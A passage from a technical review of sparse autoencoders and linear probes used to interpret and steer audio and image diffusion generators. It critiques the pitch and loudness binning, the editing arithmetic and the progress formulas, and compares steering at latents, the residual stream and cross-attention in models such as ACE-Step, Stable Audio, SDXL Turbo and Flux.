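Biases can preserve the difference in volume. Suppose one feature's strength equals the length of the latent and another's is always 1. For a latent of length 1, both normalised strengths are 1. For a latent of length 3, they are 1.34 and 0.45, so the ratio between the features still reflects the volume. Training encourages this kind of coding because the SAE has to reconstruct the latent's length from the normalised strengths.

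The latents may not get longer with volume in any case. *Learning Linearity in Audio Consistency Autoencoders via Implicit Regularization* (Torres, Moussallam and Meseguer-Brocal, 2025) tested the VAE of Stable Audio 1.0, an earlier system in the same family. The paper compared the latents of recordings whose volume had been changed with the original latents multiplied by the same factor. The difference was 4.59 times the length of the multiplied latent, whereas exact scaling would give 0. Decoding the multiplied latents also changed the timbre. One likely reason is that a VAE's training keeps latents close to a standard normal distribution, in which a vector of 64 numbers has a length of about √64 = 8 however loud the sound is.

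Torres and colleagues also trained an autoencoder of a different design to make its latents scale with volume, which reduced the difference to 0.69. Normalising latents like these would be riskier, because their length would contain most of the information about volume.

The loudness scores show that normalisation didn't erase loudness from EnCodec's features, but it may have weakened the loudness signal there and in the other latents. Training a second set of SAEs without normalisation would show by how much.

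### What the bins impose

The pitch bins follow MIDI note numbers, which count semitones:

$$n = 69 + 12\log_2\frac{\nu}{440}$$

The note C5, at 523 hertz, is number 72. A probe trained on these bins can output only semitones, even if the features change smoothly with pitch. The probe's success shows that the features distinguish neighbouring notes, but not that they are organised by note. One could test this by retuning all the recordings by a quarter tone, moving the bins by the same amount and training new probes. If accuracy stayed the same, the features would not be tied to the standard semitones.

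The equal-width bins for loudness cause a different problem, because hearing responds roughly to ratios. If the bins run from silence to the highest amplitude in the data, the lowest covers everything up to a twentieth of that amplitude (26 decibels below the maximum), while the top bin spans less than half a decibel. Many clearly different quiet sounds therefore share one label, while barely distinguishable loud sounds get different ones. The centroid bins have the same flaw. If they were 500 hertz wide, the bin from 500 to 1,000 hertz would span an octave, and the bin from 9,500 to 10,000 hertz would span less than a semitone.

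Accuracy also treats all errors alike. A loudness probe that always missed by one bin would score zero, even though its predictions would track loudness closely. The lower scores for loudness and timbre may therefore be partly due to the binning, so they are weak evidence that pitch is the most linearly encoded of the three properties.

Researchers can use continuous or soft targets instead of hard bins. *Low-Resource Guidance for Controllable Latent Audio Diffusion* (2026) trains small transformers on VAE latents to predict loudness as a continuous number. For pitch, it trains them to match CREPE's scores for every bin, which retain information about neighbouring pitches.

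### Editing a sound with probe weights

Paek and colleagues illustrate editing with a chord from the chorales. They pushed it towards the pitch C5, a brighter timbre or lower loudness, each at strengths of 1, 10, 20 and 30. They report that each edit changed the targeted property and left the others "largely preserved". They also tried singing and drums and published audio samples, but reported no measurements of side effects across many recordings.

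The arithmetic of the edit shows how little it depends on individual features. If $D$ is the matrix of the SAE's decoder directions, the edited latent is

$$\hat{x}' = b_{\text{dec}} + \frac{1}{s}\left(Df + \alpha D w_k\right)$$

where $s$ is the root mean square of $f + \alpha w_k$. The vector $Dw_k$ is the same for every frame of every recording. The edit therefore adds a fixed direction to the latent and rescales the result, which anyone could do without an SAE once they knew the direction. It also changes nearly all the features, including inactive ones, since a probe without a sparsity penalty seldom has weights of exactly zero.

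As the strength $\alpha$ grows, the original sound fades. With 16,384 features, $f$ always has a length of √16,384 = 128. If $w_k$ has a length of 1 and is perpendicular to $f$, a strength of 30 shrinks the original features to 97 per cent of their size. If $w_k$ has a length of 10, the same strength shrinks them to 39 per cent. At extreme strengths, a chorale and a drum loop would turn into the same unchanging sound. Paek and colleagues don't report the lengths of their control vectors, so the strengths they use are hard to interpret.

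The probe's predictions don't fully determine the control vector either. Adding the same vector $c$ to every row of $W^{(a)}$ changes every score by $c \cdot f$, which the softmax cancels. The probabilities stay the same, but the control vector becomes $w_k + c$. Training from small initial weights usually keeps $c$ small, but this is a result of the training method, not the audio. The difference between the rows for two bins, such as the current pitch and the desired one, doesn't depend on $c$.

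"Isolated" also needs a careful definition, because the measured properties are physically linked. A note with equally strong frequencies at 200, 400 and 600 hertz has a centroid of 400 hertz. An octave higher, the frequencies are 400, 800 and 1,200 hertz, with a centroid of 800. An edit that raised the pitch by an octave but kept the centroid at 400 would have to remove all the overtones, which would greatly change the timbre. The better test is whether the edited sound matches the same instrument playing the higher note.

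The closest large-scale evidence comes from Wang and colleagues' codec steering experiments, in which the damage to words and sound quality depended on the codec. When they deleted the features for female voices, predicted gender changed similarly in Mimi and the Qwen codec, but Mimi's speech remained clearer. Edits of pitch or loudness may still be cleaner, but these results show why a few examples aren't enough to establish that.

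Control over pitch doesn't require an SAE. *Pitch-class Steering for Diffusion-based Music Generation via Latent-space Probes* (2026) trains a probe directly on Stable Audio Open's 64-dimensional latents and uses it to guide the generator towards chosen pitch classes. An SAE would have to offer more than the probe does, such as cleaner edits or an explanation of what the probe's direction contains.

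### The order in which properties settle

Paek and colleagues also used their probes to follow DiffRhythm as it generates music. They took 500 prompts from MusicCaps, a collection of music descriptions, and generated 95 seconds of music from each in 32 steps. At every step they passed the unfinished latent through the SAE and the probes, then averaged the predicted probabilities over all frames. They measured progress for each property as

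$$s_t^{(a)} = \frac{1}{K_a}\sum_{k=1}^{K_a}\frac{\left|p_{t,k}^{(a)} - p_{0,k}^{(a)}\right|}{\left|p_{T,k}^{(a)} - p_{0,k}^{(a)}\right|}$$

where $K_a$ is the number of bins, $p_{t,k}^{(a)}$ is the average probability of bin $k$ at step $t$, and the steps run from 0 to $T$ = 31. Pitch settled first, at around step 21, followed by timbre. Loudness came last and, according to the paper, "remains unresolved by the final step".

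The formula doesn't allow that. At $t = T$, the numerator and denominator are identical for every bin, so progress is exactly 1 for all three properties. The step numbering might explain the discrepancy. Thirty-two updates produce 33 latents, counting the initial noise, so the researchers may have compared step 31 with the finished latent one update later. "Unresolved" could also mean that loudness was still changing quickly near the end. Either reading would mean that loudness settles late, which doesn't show that it is unfinished in the music. Showing that would require an independent target, such as a loudness specified in the prompt.

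The formula can also give progress values above 1, although Paek and colleagues state that progress lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a bin's probability starts at 0.10 and ends at 0.12. If it reaches 0.30 on the way, the bin contributes 10 to the sum, which adds 0.15 to the average for pitch, with its 66 bins, and 0.5 to the average for loudness or timbre. If the probability falls to 0.08 instead, the bin counts as complete although its probability has moved away from the final value. Bins that barely change between start and finish can therefore dominate the result.

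The unfinished latents are also unlike the ones used to train the SAE and the probes, because they still contain noise. DiffRhythm learns to follow straight paths from noise $z_0$ to a finished latent $z_1$:

$$z_\tau = (1-\tau)\,z_0 + \tau z_1$$

Here $\tau$ runs from 0 to 1. If the steps are evenly spaced, the latent at step 21 is roughly 68 per cent finished music and 32 per cent noise. Pitch may seem to settle there because the pitch probe still works with that much noise and the loudness probe doesn't. A simple control would be to mix noise into finished latents in the same proportions and run the probes on them. If the probes detected pitch, timbre and loudness in the same order, the order would reflect their sensitivity to noise rather than how DiffRhythm generates music.

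*Diff-TONE* (Baoueb, Bie and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem by recognising instruments from the generator's prediction of the finished latent at each step. This prediction suits a classifier better than the noisy latent does. For a flow-matching model, the corresponding prediction is $z_\tau + (1-\tau)v$, where $z_\tau$ is the noisy latent and $v$ is the velocity the network computes at that step.

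The progress measure averages over frames, so it also can't distinguish a melody from the same notes in another order. The overall mix of pitches may have settled while the tune is still changing.

Separate evidence that pitch is settled before timbre comes from changing the prompt partway through generation. Baoueb and colleagues had Stable Audio Open generate a single piano note in 50 steps and replaced "piano" with "violin" at different points. Replacing the word after about 10 steps changed both the note and the instrument, replacing it after 28 kept the note but made it sound like a violin, and replacing it after 40 changed nothing. This evidence comes from changing the input and listening to the output, so it doesn't depend on how well a probe copes with noise.

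The researchers then edited music for 90 pairs of instruments, with ten prompts for each starting instrument. They changed the prompt at the last step where their classifier's prediction of the instrument changed. This preserved the notes better than changing the prompt halfway through or at a random step, but changing it halfway through produced the desired instrument more often. The results suggest that notes settle before instruments in Stable Audio Open, but they don't cover loudness.

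### Properties chosen in advance

The SAE learns its features without labels, but the probes can connect them only to the 106 bins that Paek and colleagues defined. A feature for vibrato, echo or a sung consonant would have no bin of its own. If the sounds that activate it tend to be bright, it might still get a large weight for bright timbre, and a researcher who read only the weights would then misidentify it.

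Finding an unexpected property requires some other clue, such as the ring of harmony features that Lin and Xia found by following pitch shifts. In minor keys, those features followed the relative major key, which uses the same basic set of notes. Lin and Xia trained a supervised probe to detect this pattern only after they had found it. Someone starting with a list of familiar musical properties would have had little reason to include it.

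Paek and colleagues plan to add probes for rhythm, harmony and instruments. Each probe needs a reliable way to measure its property, and there is no simple formula for identifying instruments. Baoueb and colleagues trained an instrument classifier directly on Stable Audio Open latents from real recordings, then tested it on 100 generated clips. Its output matched the instrument in the prompt 10 per cent of the time, which is chance for ten instruments. Training it to imitate MERT, a model that analyses music, raised this to 38 per cent, and a classifier using MERT itself reached 53 per cent. Some of the clips didn't contain the requested instrument, so even a perfect classifier would have scored below 100 per cent.

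## Where in a music generator the autoencoder is attached

Paek and colleagues attached their sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to latents, outside the network that composes the music. Researchers can also attach an SAE inside that network. The site affects which features researchers find and what those features can explain.

### Latents, residual stream and cross-attention

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) could be attached at several points in Stable Audio 3, an open music generator from 2026. The model's own autoencoder turns each second of music into about 11 frames of 256 numbers, called latents, and a transformer removes noise from them over eight steps. In the smaller version, the transformer's residual stream has 1,024 numbers per frame and runs through 20 blocks. Cross-attention layers add information from the prompt to this stream. An SAE could take its input from the latents, from the residual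 stream after one of the blocks, or from the output of a cross-attention layer.

An SAE trained on latents describes the space a generator works in, but not how the generator computes. DiffRhythm and Stable Audio 2 share an encoder, so one SAE trained on encoded recordings would fit both, even if they generate music in very different ways. Following the latents from step to step shows when a property of the output changes, but not which layers changed it.

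Latents hold detail that a prompt can't specify. *Pitch-class Steering for Diffusion-based Music Generation via Latent-space Probes* used a probe to steer Stable Audio Open toward specific melodies, such as a scale rising from F3 to F4. This guidance raised the share of pitched frames that matched the requested pitch class from 0.11 to 0.27. When the same clips were scored against transposed versions of the melodies, the share was only 0.07 to 0.08. The music matched the prompt about as well as before, so the probe controlled something that the prompt had left open.

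The residual stream combines the prompt, the unfinished sound and the results of earlier layers. The SAEs on MusicGen and CosyVoice3 took their input from it. In *Mood Vectors in Audio Diffusion*, Camporese found a direction for mood in the residual stream of Stable Audio 3 and used it to shift music from grief to euphoria without changing the prompt.

### Word vectors in cross-attention

Cross-attention layers are more directly connected to language. In each attention head, a frame receives a weighted average of the prompt's value vectors, and the audio being generated affects only the weights. If the prompt were the single token "violin", its weight would always be 1, and every frame would receive the same vector whatever the music sounded like. With two tokens, "calm" and "violin", one frame might receive 0.2 of the first vector and 0.8 of the second.

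Real layers have several heads, and the text encoder mixes information between words before the layer receives their vectors. But these vectors still come from text, so an SAE attached here works on sums of a limited number of directions, many of which correspond to words. This is close to the assumption behind SAEs, and the features may be easy to name because the prompt already contains words for them.

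The same property limits what researchers can learn from the site. In *Melodia*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on attention weights from AudioLDM2, a music and sound generator built on a U-Net (a network that shrinks its input in stages and then expands it again). The classifiers had to recognise the instrument, style or mood named in the prompt. Average accuracy was above 70 per cent with cross-attention weights and below 40 per cent with self-attention weights, which link moments of the music to each other. The cross-attention test was easier because it used the weights for the word the classifier had to identify.

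Their editing experiment, which is more informative, turned a drum recording into violin music. Copying the original's self-attention weights into layers 8 to 14 preserved its beat, but copying cross-attention weights did not. Melody and rhythm in AudioLDM2 therefore seem to depend largely on activity that an SAE on cross-attention outputs would not receive.

### Tracing a concept to a few layers

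*TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering* (Staniszewski, Zaleska et al., 2026) is the most thorough study of this site. It first uses activation patching, which copies part of a network's activity from one run into another, to find which cross-attention layers matter in AudioLDM2, Stable Audio Open and ACE-Step, a flow-matching music generator.

The method starts with pairs of prompts that differ in one concept, such as "a violin plays a droning melody" and "a trumpet plays a droning melody". The researchers run the generator on the violin prompt and save the keys and values from every cross-attention layer. They then run it on the trumpet prompt, but replace one layer's keys and values with the saved violin ones. If the result sounds like a violin, that layer strongly influences which instrument is heard.

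To measure the influence, they used models that score how well a sound matches a description: CLAP for vocal gender, and a music model called MuQ for everything else. The impact of layer $l$ on concept $c$ is

$$I(l,c) = \frac{s_l - s_0}{s_1 - s_0}$$

where $s_0$ is the match with "violin" when every layer receives the trumpet prompt, $s_1$ is the match when every layer receives the violin prompt, and $s_l$ is the match when only layer $l$ does. If these are 0.20, 0.40 and 0.30, the layer's impact is 0.5, so by itself it produces half of the full change.

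Staniszewski and colleagues tested vocal gender, tempo, mood, six instruments and three genres, with about 230 prompt pairs per concept and eight random starting points for each prompt. They averaged each layer's impact over the concepts and selected layers that scored at least 0.10. In ACE-Step, only 2 of 24 layers passed, with scores of 0.49 and 0.29. In Stable Audio Open, 3 of 24 passed, with scores of 0.51, 0.22 and 0.12. In AudioLDM2, layers 45, 46 and 51 of 64 passed, but the researchers treat all layers from 45 to 51 as selected.

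They call these layers a "semantic bottleneck". Some cross-attention layers had to carry the concepts, because the paired prompts differ only in their words, and words enter the generator only through cross-attention. It is surprising that so few layers carry them, and that the same ones do so for instruments, voices and genres.

A second experiment tested whether the other layers could also be used to steer the music. The researchers steered each generator with a difference of means, which is its average activation on prompts with a concept minus its average on prompts without it. *Activation Patching for Interpretable Steering in Music Generation* had earlier used such directions to control tempo and brightness. The table gives average scores for piano, tempo, mood and female vocals. A higher score means more of the concept for the same disturbance to the music, and scores are comparable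 only within a column.

| Layers steered | AudioLDM2 | Stable Audio Open | ACE-Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected layers only | 0.406 | 0.334 | 0.083 |
| All layers | 0.149 | 0.310 | 0.055 |
| All except the selected layers | 0.031 | 0.158 | 0.021 |

The bottleneck is clearest in AudioLDM2. In Stable Audio Open, steering every layer except the selected ones still achieved half the score of steering all layers. The ACE-Step results differ between concepts in a way the average does not show. Without the two selected layers, the score for piano fell from 0.060 to slightly below zero, but the score for mood fell only from 0.043 to 0.036. The two layers may control whether a piano plays, but other layers can also make a song happier.

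### SAE features against a difference of means

Staniszewski and colleagues then trained one SAE on the output of each selected layer in ACE-Step. The outputs have 2,560 entries. One SAE has 5,120 features, with an average of 32 active, and explains 78 per cent of the variance. The other has 10,240 features, with 64 active, and explains 76 per cent.

These SAEs are much sparser than the ones on EnCodec latents. By the earlier formula, interference is √(32/2560) = 0.11 in one layer and √(64/2560) = 0.16 in the other, both lower than in Gemma-2-2B. The researchers set the number of active features, but the SAEs still reconstruct the outputs fairly well with so few, so density isn't an obstacle at this site.

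To steer towards a concept, they ranked features by their activity on contrasting prompts, such as "a jazz piece, with piano" and "a jazz piece". The score for feature $j$ is

$$\mu_j^{+}\,\log\!\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu_j^{-} + \epsilon}\right)$$

where $\mu_j^{+}$ is its average strength with the concept, $\mu_j^{-}$ its average strength without it, and $\epsilon$ a small constant that prevents division by zero. A feature with averages of 2 and 0.1 scores about 4.8, and one with averages of 2 and 2 scores 0.8. The researchers added up the decoder directions of the best features and added a multiple of this sum to the layer's output.

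The benchmark covers nine concepts: piano, violin, acoustic or electric guitar, mood, tempo, male or female vocals, rapped or sung vocals, jazz or rock, and classical or electronic music. For each concept, the researchers generated 100 thirty-second tracks at 15 steering strengths in each direction. They measured alignment (how much closer the music came to a description of the concept) and preservation (how similar it remained to the unsteered track). A method's score is the area under the curve of alignment against preservation, so a method scores well if it can, for example, add a piano while keeping the rest of the piece similar.

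| Method | Where it acts | Score with MuQ | Score with CLAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | Two selected layers | 0.118 ± 0.019 | 0.070 ± 0.013 |
| Difference of means | Two selected layers | 0.104 ± 0.019 | 0.065 ± 0.011 |
| Difference of means | All 24 layers | 0.075 ± 0.016 | 0.046 ± 0.010 |
| Concept Sliders, a fine-tuning method | Weights in every block | 0.086 ± 0.010 | 0.067 ± 0.011 |
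| Changing the prompt partway | Prompt | 0.084 ± 0.019 | 0.049 ± 0.010 |

The SAE scores highest on both measures, but its error range overlaps with the difference of means' range. Those ranges mostly reflect how much the concepts vary in difficulty. Because both methods were tested on the same nine concepts, comparing them concept by concept is fairer. With MuQ, the SAE leads on seven of the nine, by an average of 0.014 with a standard error of about 0.007. With CLAP, it leads on five. These results suggest a small advantage for the SAE but don't establish one. Choosing the right layers had a larger effect, raising the difference-of-means score by 0.029.

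The SAE also had more tuning. For each concept, the researchers tried 36 combinations of feature counts in the two layers on separate prompts and kept the best. The best combination for piano used 5 features in one layer and 20 in the other. For mood it used 500 and 10, and a sum of 510 directions is hard to interpret as a single unit.

The two methods are also more alike than their names suggest. If an SAE reconstructs activations well, the difference of means is approximately

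$$\sum_j \left(\mu_j^{+} - \mu_j^{-}\right) d_j$$

where $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$. The difference of means is thus a weighted sum of all the features' directions, while the SAE method keeps the features that best mark the concept and weights them equally. Any advantage of the SAE may come from leaving out many small, irrelevant differences.

### What listeners heard

Thirty-two listeners also compared the methods on piano, vocal gender and tempo. They moved a slider to change the steering strength while the music played and rated each method from 1 to 5. For how seamlessly the concept entered the music, SAE steering averaged 3.22 and difference-of-means steering in the same layers averaged 3.32. SAE steering had a small lead on all three concepts when scored with MuQ, but the listeners' ratings didn't confirm it.

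Both averages are near the middle of the scale, and only seven people completed all 15 trials. The study does support the choice of layers. When listeners compared the two versions of the difference of means, they preferred steering in the selected layers 47 per cent of the time and in all layers 15 per cent. The rest were ties.

The researchers also checked the automatic scores against measurements that involve no text. As steering increased, MuQ's score for a cheerful mood rose with the brightness of the sound (a correlation of 0.998). But this correlation was between averages over 100 clips at each steering strength, and any two quantities that rise steadily with strength will correlate strongly. The result shows that steering changed the sound in the expected direction, but not that MuQ can rank two similar methods.

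### The best site depends on the quality

Spanio and Rodà (2026), in *A Quantized Native Runtime for On-Device Semantic Audio Generation*, compared sites within Stable Audio 3 for making music sound "sweet" or "sour", since people associate certain sounds with tastes. They steered with a difference of means at each site and measured the effect with a model that predicts taste ratings from audio. They also ran two independent checks, using CLAP and a measure of how far the steered clips drifted from ordinary output. The table shows the results for "sour" at one strength per site.

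| Site | Change in predicted sourness | Change in CLAP match | Drift from ordinary output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | +0.42 | +1.77 | 561 |
| Latents | +0.39 | +1.34 | 365 |
| Text embedding | +0.30 | −3.04 | 935 |

Steering the latents gave nearly as much sourness as steering the residual stream, with less damage. Steering toward "sweet" worked well only in the middle and later part of the residual stream. Changing the text embedding, which is the encoded prompt, failed for both tastes. The same kind of edit scored lowest in the ACE-Step benchmark, at 0.014, so being close to the prompt is evidently not enough to make a site good for steering.

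The way a direction was derived also mattered. For "sweet", a direction derived from prompts worked at low strength but had the opposite effect at higher strength, while one derived from recordings that people had rated as sweet kept working. Spanio and Rodà point out that the prompt-derived direction contains only what the text encoder associates with the word. No listeners judged the steered clips, so the evidence for taste comes from automatic scores.

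Both studies also found that the layers where a concept is easiest to detect aren't always the best ones to change. A probe detected taste in Stable Audio 3's early layers, but steering for "sweet" worked best at layer 16. In ACE-Step, one method picks the entries that most reliably distinguish two sets of prompts. For piano, 98 per cent of the entries it picked were outside the two selected layers, and restricting it to those layers raised its score from 0.049 to 0.102. A high probing score is therefore a poor reason to attach an SAE to a particular layer if the aim is control.

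### Control of known concepts and discovery of unknown ones

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, distinguish between using SAEs to act on a concept the researcher has already specified, such as making a model mention a bridge, and using them to discover one the researcher could not have specified, such as which qualities of a headline attract clicks. They argue that the disappointing results on text concern known concepts, for which prompting and simple classifiers are strong alternatives, and that SAEs are more useful for discovery because they produce a list of candidate concepts.

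The ACE-Step benchmark belongs to the first category. The researchers chose the nine concepts, wrote prompts with and without each one, and used those prompts to select the features. Someone who hadn't thought of vibrato would not learn this way that the SAE had a feature for it. Staniszewski and colleagues acknowledge that the localisation has the same limit, because it can't find a concept that the generator doesn't produce when prompted.

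Even so, SAEs do comparatively well here on the kind of task where *AxBench* found them weak on text. They match or beat the difference of means, and they beat the prompt-based methods. The comparison isn't direct, though, because *AxBench* tested whether a concept appeared in a fluent answer, which suits prompting, while the music benchmark rewards gradual changes to an otherwise unchanged piece, which are hard to request in words.

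To discover a quality that nobody had requested, someone would have to start from the features and listen to the music that activates them. Singh and colleagues did this with MusicGen without using a text prompt, so the feature names could not have come from one.

### A different activation at every step

In the TADA experiments, ACE-Step ran for 30 steps and computed new activations at each one. It has 24 cross-attention layers, so each frame has 720 cross-attention outputs. A direction that adds a piano at one step may have a different effect at another.

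Staniszewski and colleagues therefore computed separate steering vectors for each step, which gave 60 difference-of-means vectors per concept across two layers. But they trained only one SAE per layer, using outputs from every fifth step, so the same features cover the entire process. For image generators, some researchers build time into the SAE itself, as in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026).

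One SAE may be unusually easy to share across steps in cross-attention, because the value vectors depend on the prompt and stay the same at every step while only the attention weights change. In the residual stream, the representation of the sound also changes. Training one SAE at each site and comparing how much variance each explains at every step would test this.

Timing also affects how much damage steering does. Spanio and Rodà added the "sour" direction in either the first four or the last four of Stable Audio 3's eight steps. Predicted sourness rose by about the same amount (0.53 and 0.52), but early steering lowered the CLAP match by 4.26, while late steering raised it by 0.80 and caused less than half the drift. Spanio and Rodà suggest that early steps set the overall structure and late ones shape the timbre. In the pitch-class study, steering likewise began only after 40 per cent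 of the steps, because the probe was unreliable on noisier latents.

### How far this counts against the case for failed transfer

The ACE-Step results show that SAEs can produce useful features in a music generator, which refutes the broadest version of the claim that they don't transfer. Even with continuous latents and repeated denoising, the features are sparse, change the music in the intended way, and work about as well as the best simple alternative.

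They are much weaker evidence against Paek and colleagues' narrower argument that units of sound lack the meaning that words have. At the cross-attention layers, the SAE works on vectors that the generator has computed from words, so its success there is partly a success on text. Audio should be hardest to interpret for qualities such as melody, rhythm and the fine detail of a performance, and the only such quality in the benchmark is tempo.

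A stricter test would use ACE-Step to generate many pieces from one fixed prompt and different random starting points, so that the pieces differ in ways the prompt did not determine. Researchers could train SAEs on the latents, the residual stream and the cross-attention outputs of the same runs. If listeners could name features that distinguish the pieces, and steering with those features changed the named qualities, the names could not have come from differences in the prompt. Staniszewski and colleagues leave the residual stream and self-attention for later work.

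## Whether the approach extends to image generators

Paek and colleagues write that their framework should extend to generators that work in a visual latent space, such as image and video generators, but all of their experiments use audio. Several studies support part of this claim, that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find useful features in image generators. The other part is that their own method works there, which would mean training an SAE on an image autoencoder's latents and using probes to connect its features to measured properties. Good results from inside a generator's network don't establish this second part, just as the ACE-Step results didn't settle the question for audio latents.

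### SAEs on SDXL Turbo

Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, trained SAEs on SDXL Turbo, a version of Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) distilled to generate images in one to four steps. Its network is a U-Net with 11 transformer blocks that bring in the prompt through cross-attention. The researchers picked the four blocks with the largest effect on the image and trained an SAE on each block's update, the residual stream after the block minus the residual stream before it. The blocks also contain self-attention, so these SAEs, unlike those trained on ACE-Step's cross-attention outputs, receive information that one part of the picture passes to another.

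The training data came from one-step generations for 1.5 million captions. Each image yields a 16 by 16 grid of activations per block, for a total of 384 million activations per block, each with 1,280 numbers. The best SAEs had 5,120 features, 160 of them active at each position. The earlier formula gives an interference of √(160/1280) = 0.35, somewhat more than in Gemma-2-2B (0.26) and much less than in CLIP with 500 active features (0.81).

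The SAEs also worked on generation processes they had not been trained on. Explained variance stayed high when SDXL Turbo ran for four steps and when the original SDXL ran for 20. The set of active features quickly became stable across steps. Some of this stability probably comes from the activations rather than the SAE. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* reports that in Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older model, assuming that an activation stays the same for ten steps explains 57 per cent of its variance. SDXL is also closely related to SDXL Turbo, so the result doesn't show that features transfer between unrelated generators.

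Steering SDXL required one adjustment. SDXL uses classifier-free guidance, which runs the network twice per step, with and without the prompt, and exaggerates the difference:

$$\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{without}} + w\,(\epsilon_{\text{with}} - \epsilon_{\text{without}})$$

Suppose a feature shifts the network's output by $v$. Adding it to the runs with and without the prompt shifts the guided result by $v$, because the difference between the runs stays the same. Adding it to the run with the prompt and subtracting it from the run without the prompt shifts the result by $(2w-1)v$, where $w$ is the guidance strength. At a typical strength of 7.5, this shift is $14v$. Surkov and colleagues used the second method after finding that features added to both runs largely inhibit each other.

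### The RIEBench editing test

To measure what the features do, Surkov and colleagues built a benchmark called RIEBench. It starts with two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "a cute little pig with big eyes" and the same sentence with "bunny". The generator runs on both from the same noise, and a segmentation model marks the animal in each picture. The researchers then rerun the bunny prompt while subtracting some of the bunny's features and adding some of the pig's. They rank features by

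$$\gamma_j = \frac{s_j^{\text{source}}}{\sum_i s_i^{\text{source}}} - \frac{s_j^{\text{target}}}{\sum_i s_i^{\text{target}}}$$

where $s_j$ is a feature's average strength inside the marked area. A feature that supplies 12 per cent of the total strength in the pig and 2 per cent in the bunny scores 0.10.

The benchmark has 296 prompt pairs in nine categories, including changes of object, pose, colour, material and style. CLIP measures how well each edited picture matches the desired prompt, and LPIPS measures how much it differs visually from the original. For a given amount of visual change, editing SAE features brought the picture closer to the prompt than editing single neurons did in every category except deleting an object, where the object often moved elsewhere instead of disappearing.

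The SAE edits also beat a simpler method that transfers the block's whole update inside the marked area. That method was still highly effective, and the SAE edit gets closer to it as more features are transferred, apart from the SAE's reconstruction error. The SAE therefore helps by letting a researcher transfer part of the difference between two pictures. The comparison didn't include an SAE with random weights, so it doesn't show how much of this benefit depends on learning the right features.

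The selected features also suggest that different blocks handle different attributes. One late block supplied most of the features for colour, material, background and style, and the block before it supplied most of those for objects and details. A third block seemed to control composition when the researchers steered it by hand, but the benchmark seldom selected its features. This may be because the paired prompts produce pictures with similar layouts, so there is little difference in composition to transfer. In ACE-Step, by contrast, the same two layers control instruments, voices and genres.

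*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) also reports steering Stable Diffusion with SAE features, so the finding doesn't rest on SDXL Turbo alone.

### Dead features in Flux

Flux is a larger generator, with 12 billion parameters, and it uses a transformer instead of a U-Net. In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on its residual stream. At first, more than 99 per cent of the features never fired, although the SAEs still explained over 60 per cent of the variance.

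The cause was that a few dozen directions contain most of the variance in Flux's residual stream. Suppose 30 directions have a variance of 100 each and 3,000 others have a variance of 0.5 each. An SAE that reproduces only the first 30 explains 3,000 of 4,500 units of variance, or 67 per cent, and learning any one of the others would add little. The researchers therefore rescaled the activations so that every direction had the same variance. In the example, the 30 directions would then account for 1 per cent of the total. With this change, fewer than 30 per cent of the features were dead.

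The low number of live features in a standard SAE trained on Flux is a practical problem, unrelated to whether image patches have meaning, and a simple adjustment fixed most of it. Someone who looked only at that number before the adjustment might have concluded that the method doesn't transfer to images.

Shabalin and colleagues also adapted automatic labelling to images. They gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the images that most activated a feature, with the active areas painted blue, and had it write a description, then judge whether other images fitted that description. SAE features generally scored higher than neurons, though a few neurons scored extremely well. ITDA, a rival method whose directions are activations copied from the training data, scored about the same as SAEs.

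When the researchers inspected the features, they found that ITDA features mostly marked colours, textures and regions, while SAE features more often marked objects such as hats and faces. The labelling score doesn't distinguish these two kinds of feature, because "blue area" is as easy to check as "hat". Citing work by Heap and colleagues on untrained language models, the researchers warn that their pipeline may reward simple properties such as colour.

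Steering worked within limits. A feature for anime style changed the output for the prompt "A cartoon" but not for "A person". Adding features during the first five of seven steps gave good results, but adding them at every step produced visible artefacts. Subtracting features removed only small details. SAEs can thus produce features in Flux that can be named and that change the image, but a feature's effect depends on what the rest of the network is already generating.

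### Features that change over denoising steps

Surkov and colleagues applied features learned at one step to all the others. Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *TIDE*, instead tell the SAE which step it is looking at. They worked with PixArt, a generator built on a transformer, and trained one SAE for each of its 28 layers. Before encoding an activation $x$, their SAE adjusts it with a scale and a shift that depend on the step:

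$$x_{\text{mod}} = x\,(1 + \text{scale}_t) + \text{shift}_t$$

The starting values come from PixArt's own layers, which make a similar adjustment. The aim is to let one set of features describe both noisy early activations and clean late ones.

The gains over an ordinary SAE were small. On new data, the squared error fell from 0.0123 to 0.0102, and the cosine similarity between the activations and their reconstructions rose from 0.935 to 0.944. Training on a random sixteenth of the positions in each image improved the cosine similarity more, to 0.962 without the time adjustment and 0.964 with it.

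These SAEs may also not be very sparse. The largest had 73,728 features at a sparsity of 5 per cent. If that is the share of active features, about 3,700 are active at each position, compared with 4,608 numbers in the activation.

Huang and colleagues found features for objects such as a bird's beak and for spatial properties such as "near", "far" and "shadow". They searched for each feature by collecting 1,000 images that contained the object or property, so the results show that the SAE can represent properties a researcher already has in mind. They also used the features to age a face and to remove ornament from a building, but acknowledged that the edits don't match the quality of specialised methods.

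*Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* aims to show when something enters the image. It treats the activations at one position as a single trajectory through six points in the generation process. A linear model first predicts each activation from the one before, and only the part it fails to predict goes to the SAE:

$$r_i = a_i - (W_i\,a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

Suppose a cat's stripes appear at the third of six points and then fade by a tenth at each later point. Their strengths are 0, 0, 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. If a predictor multiplies each strength by 0.9 to estimate the next, the residuals are 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and 0. An SAE on the raw trajectory needs a feature that covers four points, while an SAE on the residuals needs one that covers only the point where the stripes appear.

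The researchers trained this SAE, called ReSAE, on 3.2 million trajectories from one cross-attention layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5. It has 3,840 features, with an average of 50 active per trajectory. In 64 per cent of the features, at least three fifths of the activity beyond what the linear model predicts falls on a single transition between points. The same is true of 4 per cent of the features in an SAE trained on raw trajectories.

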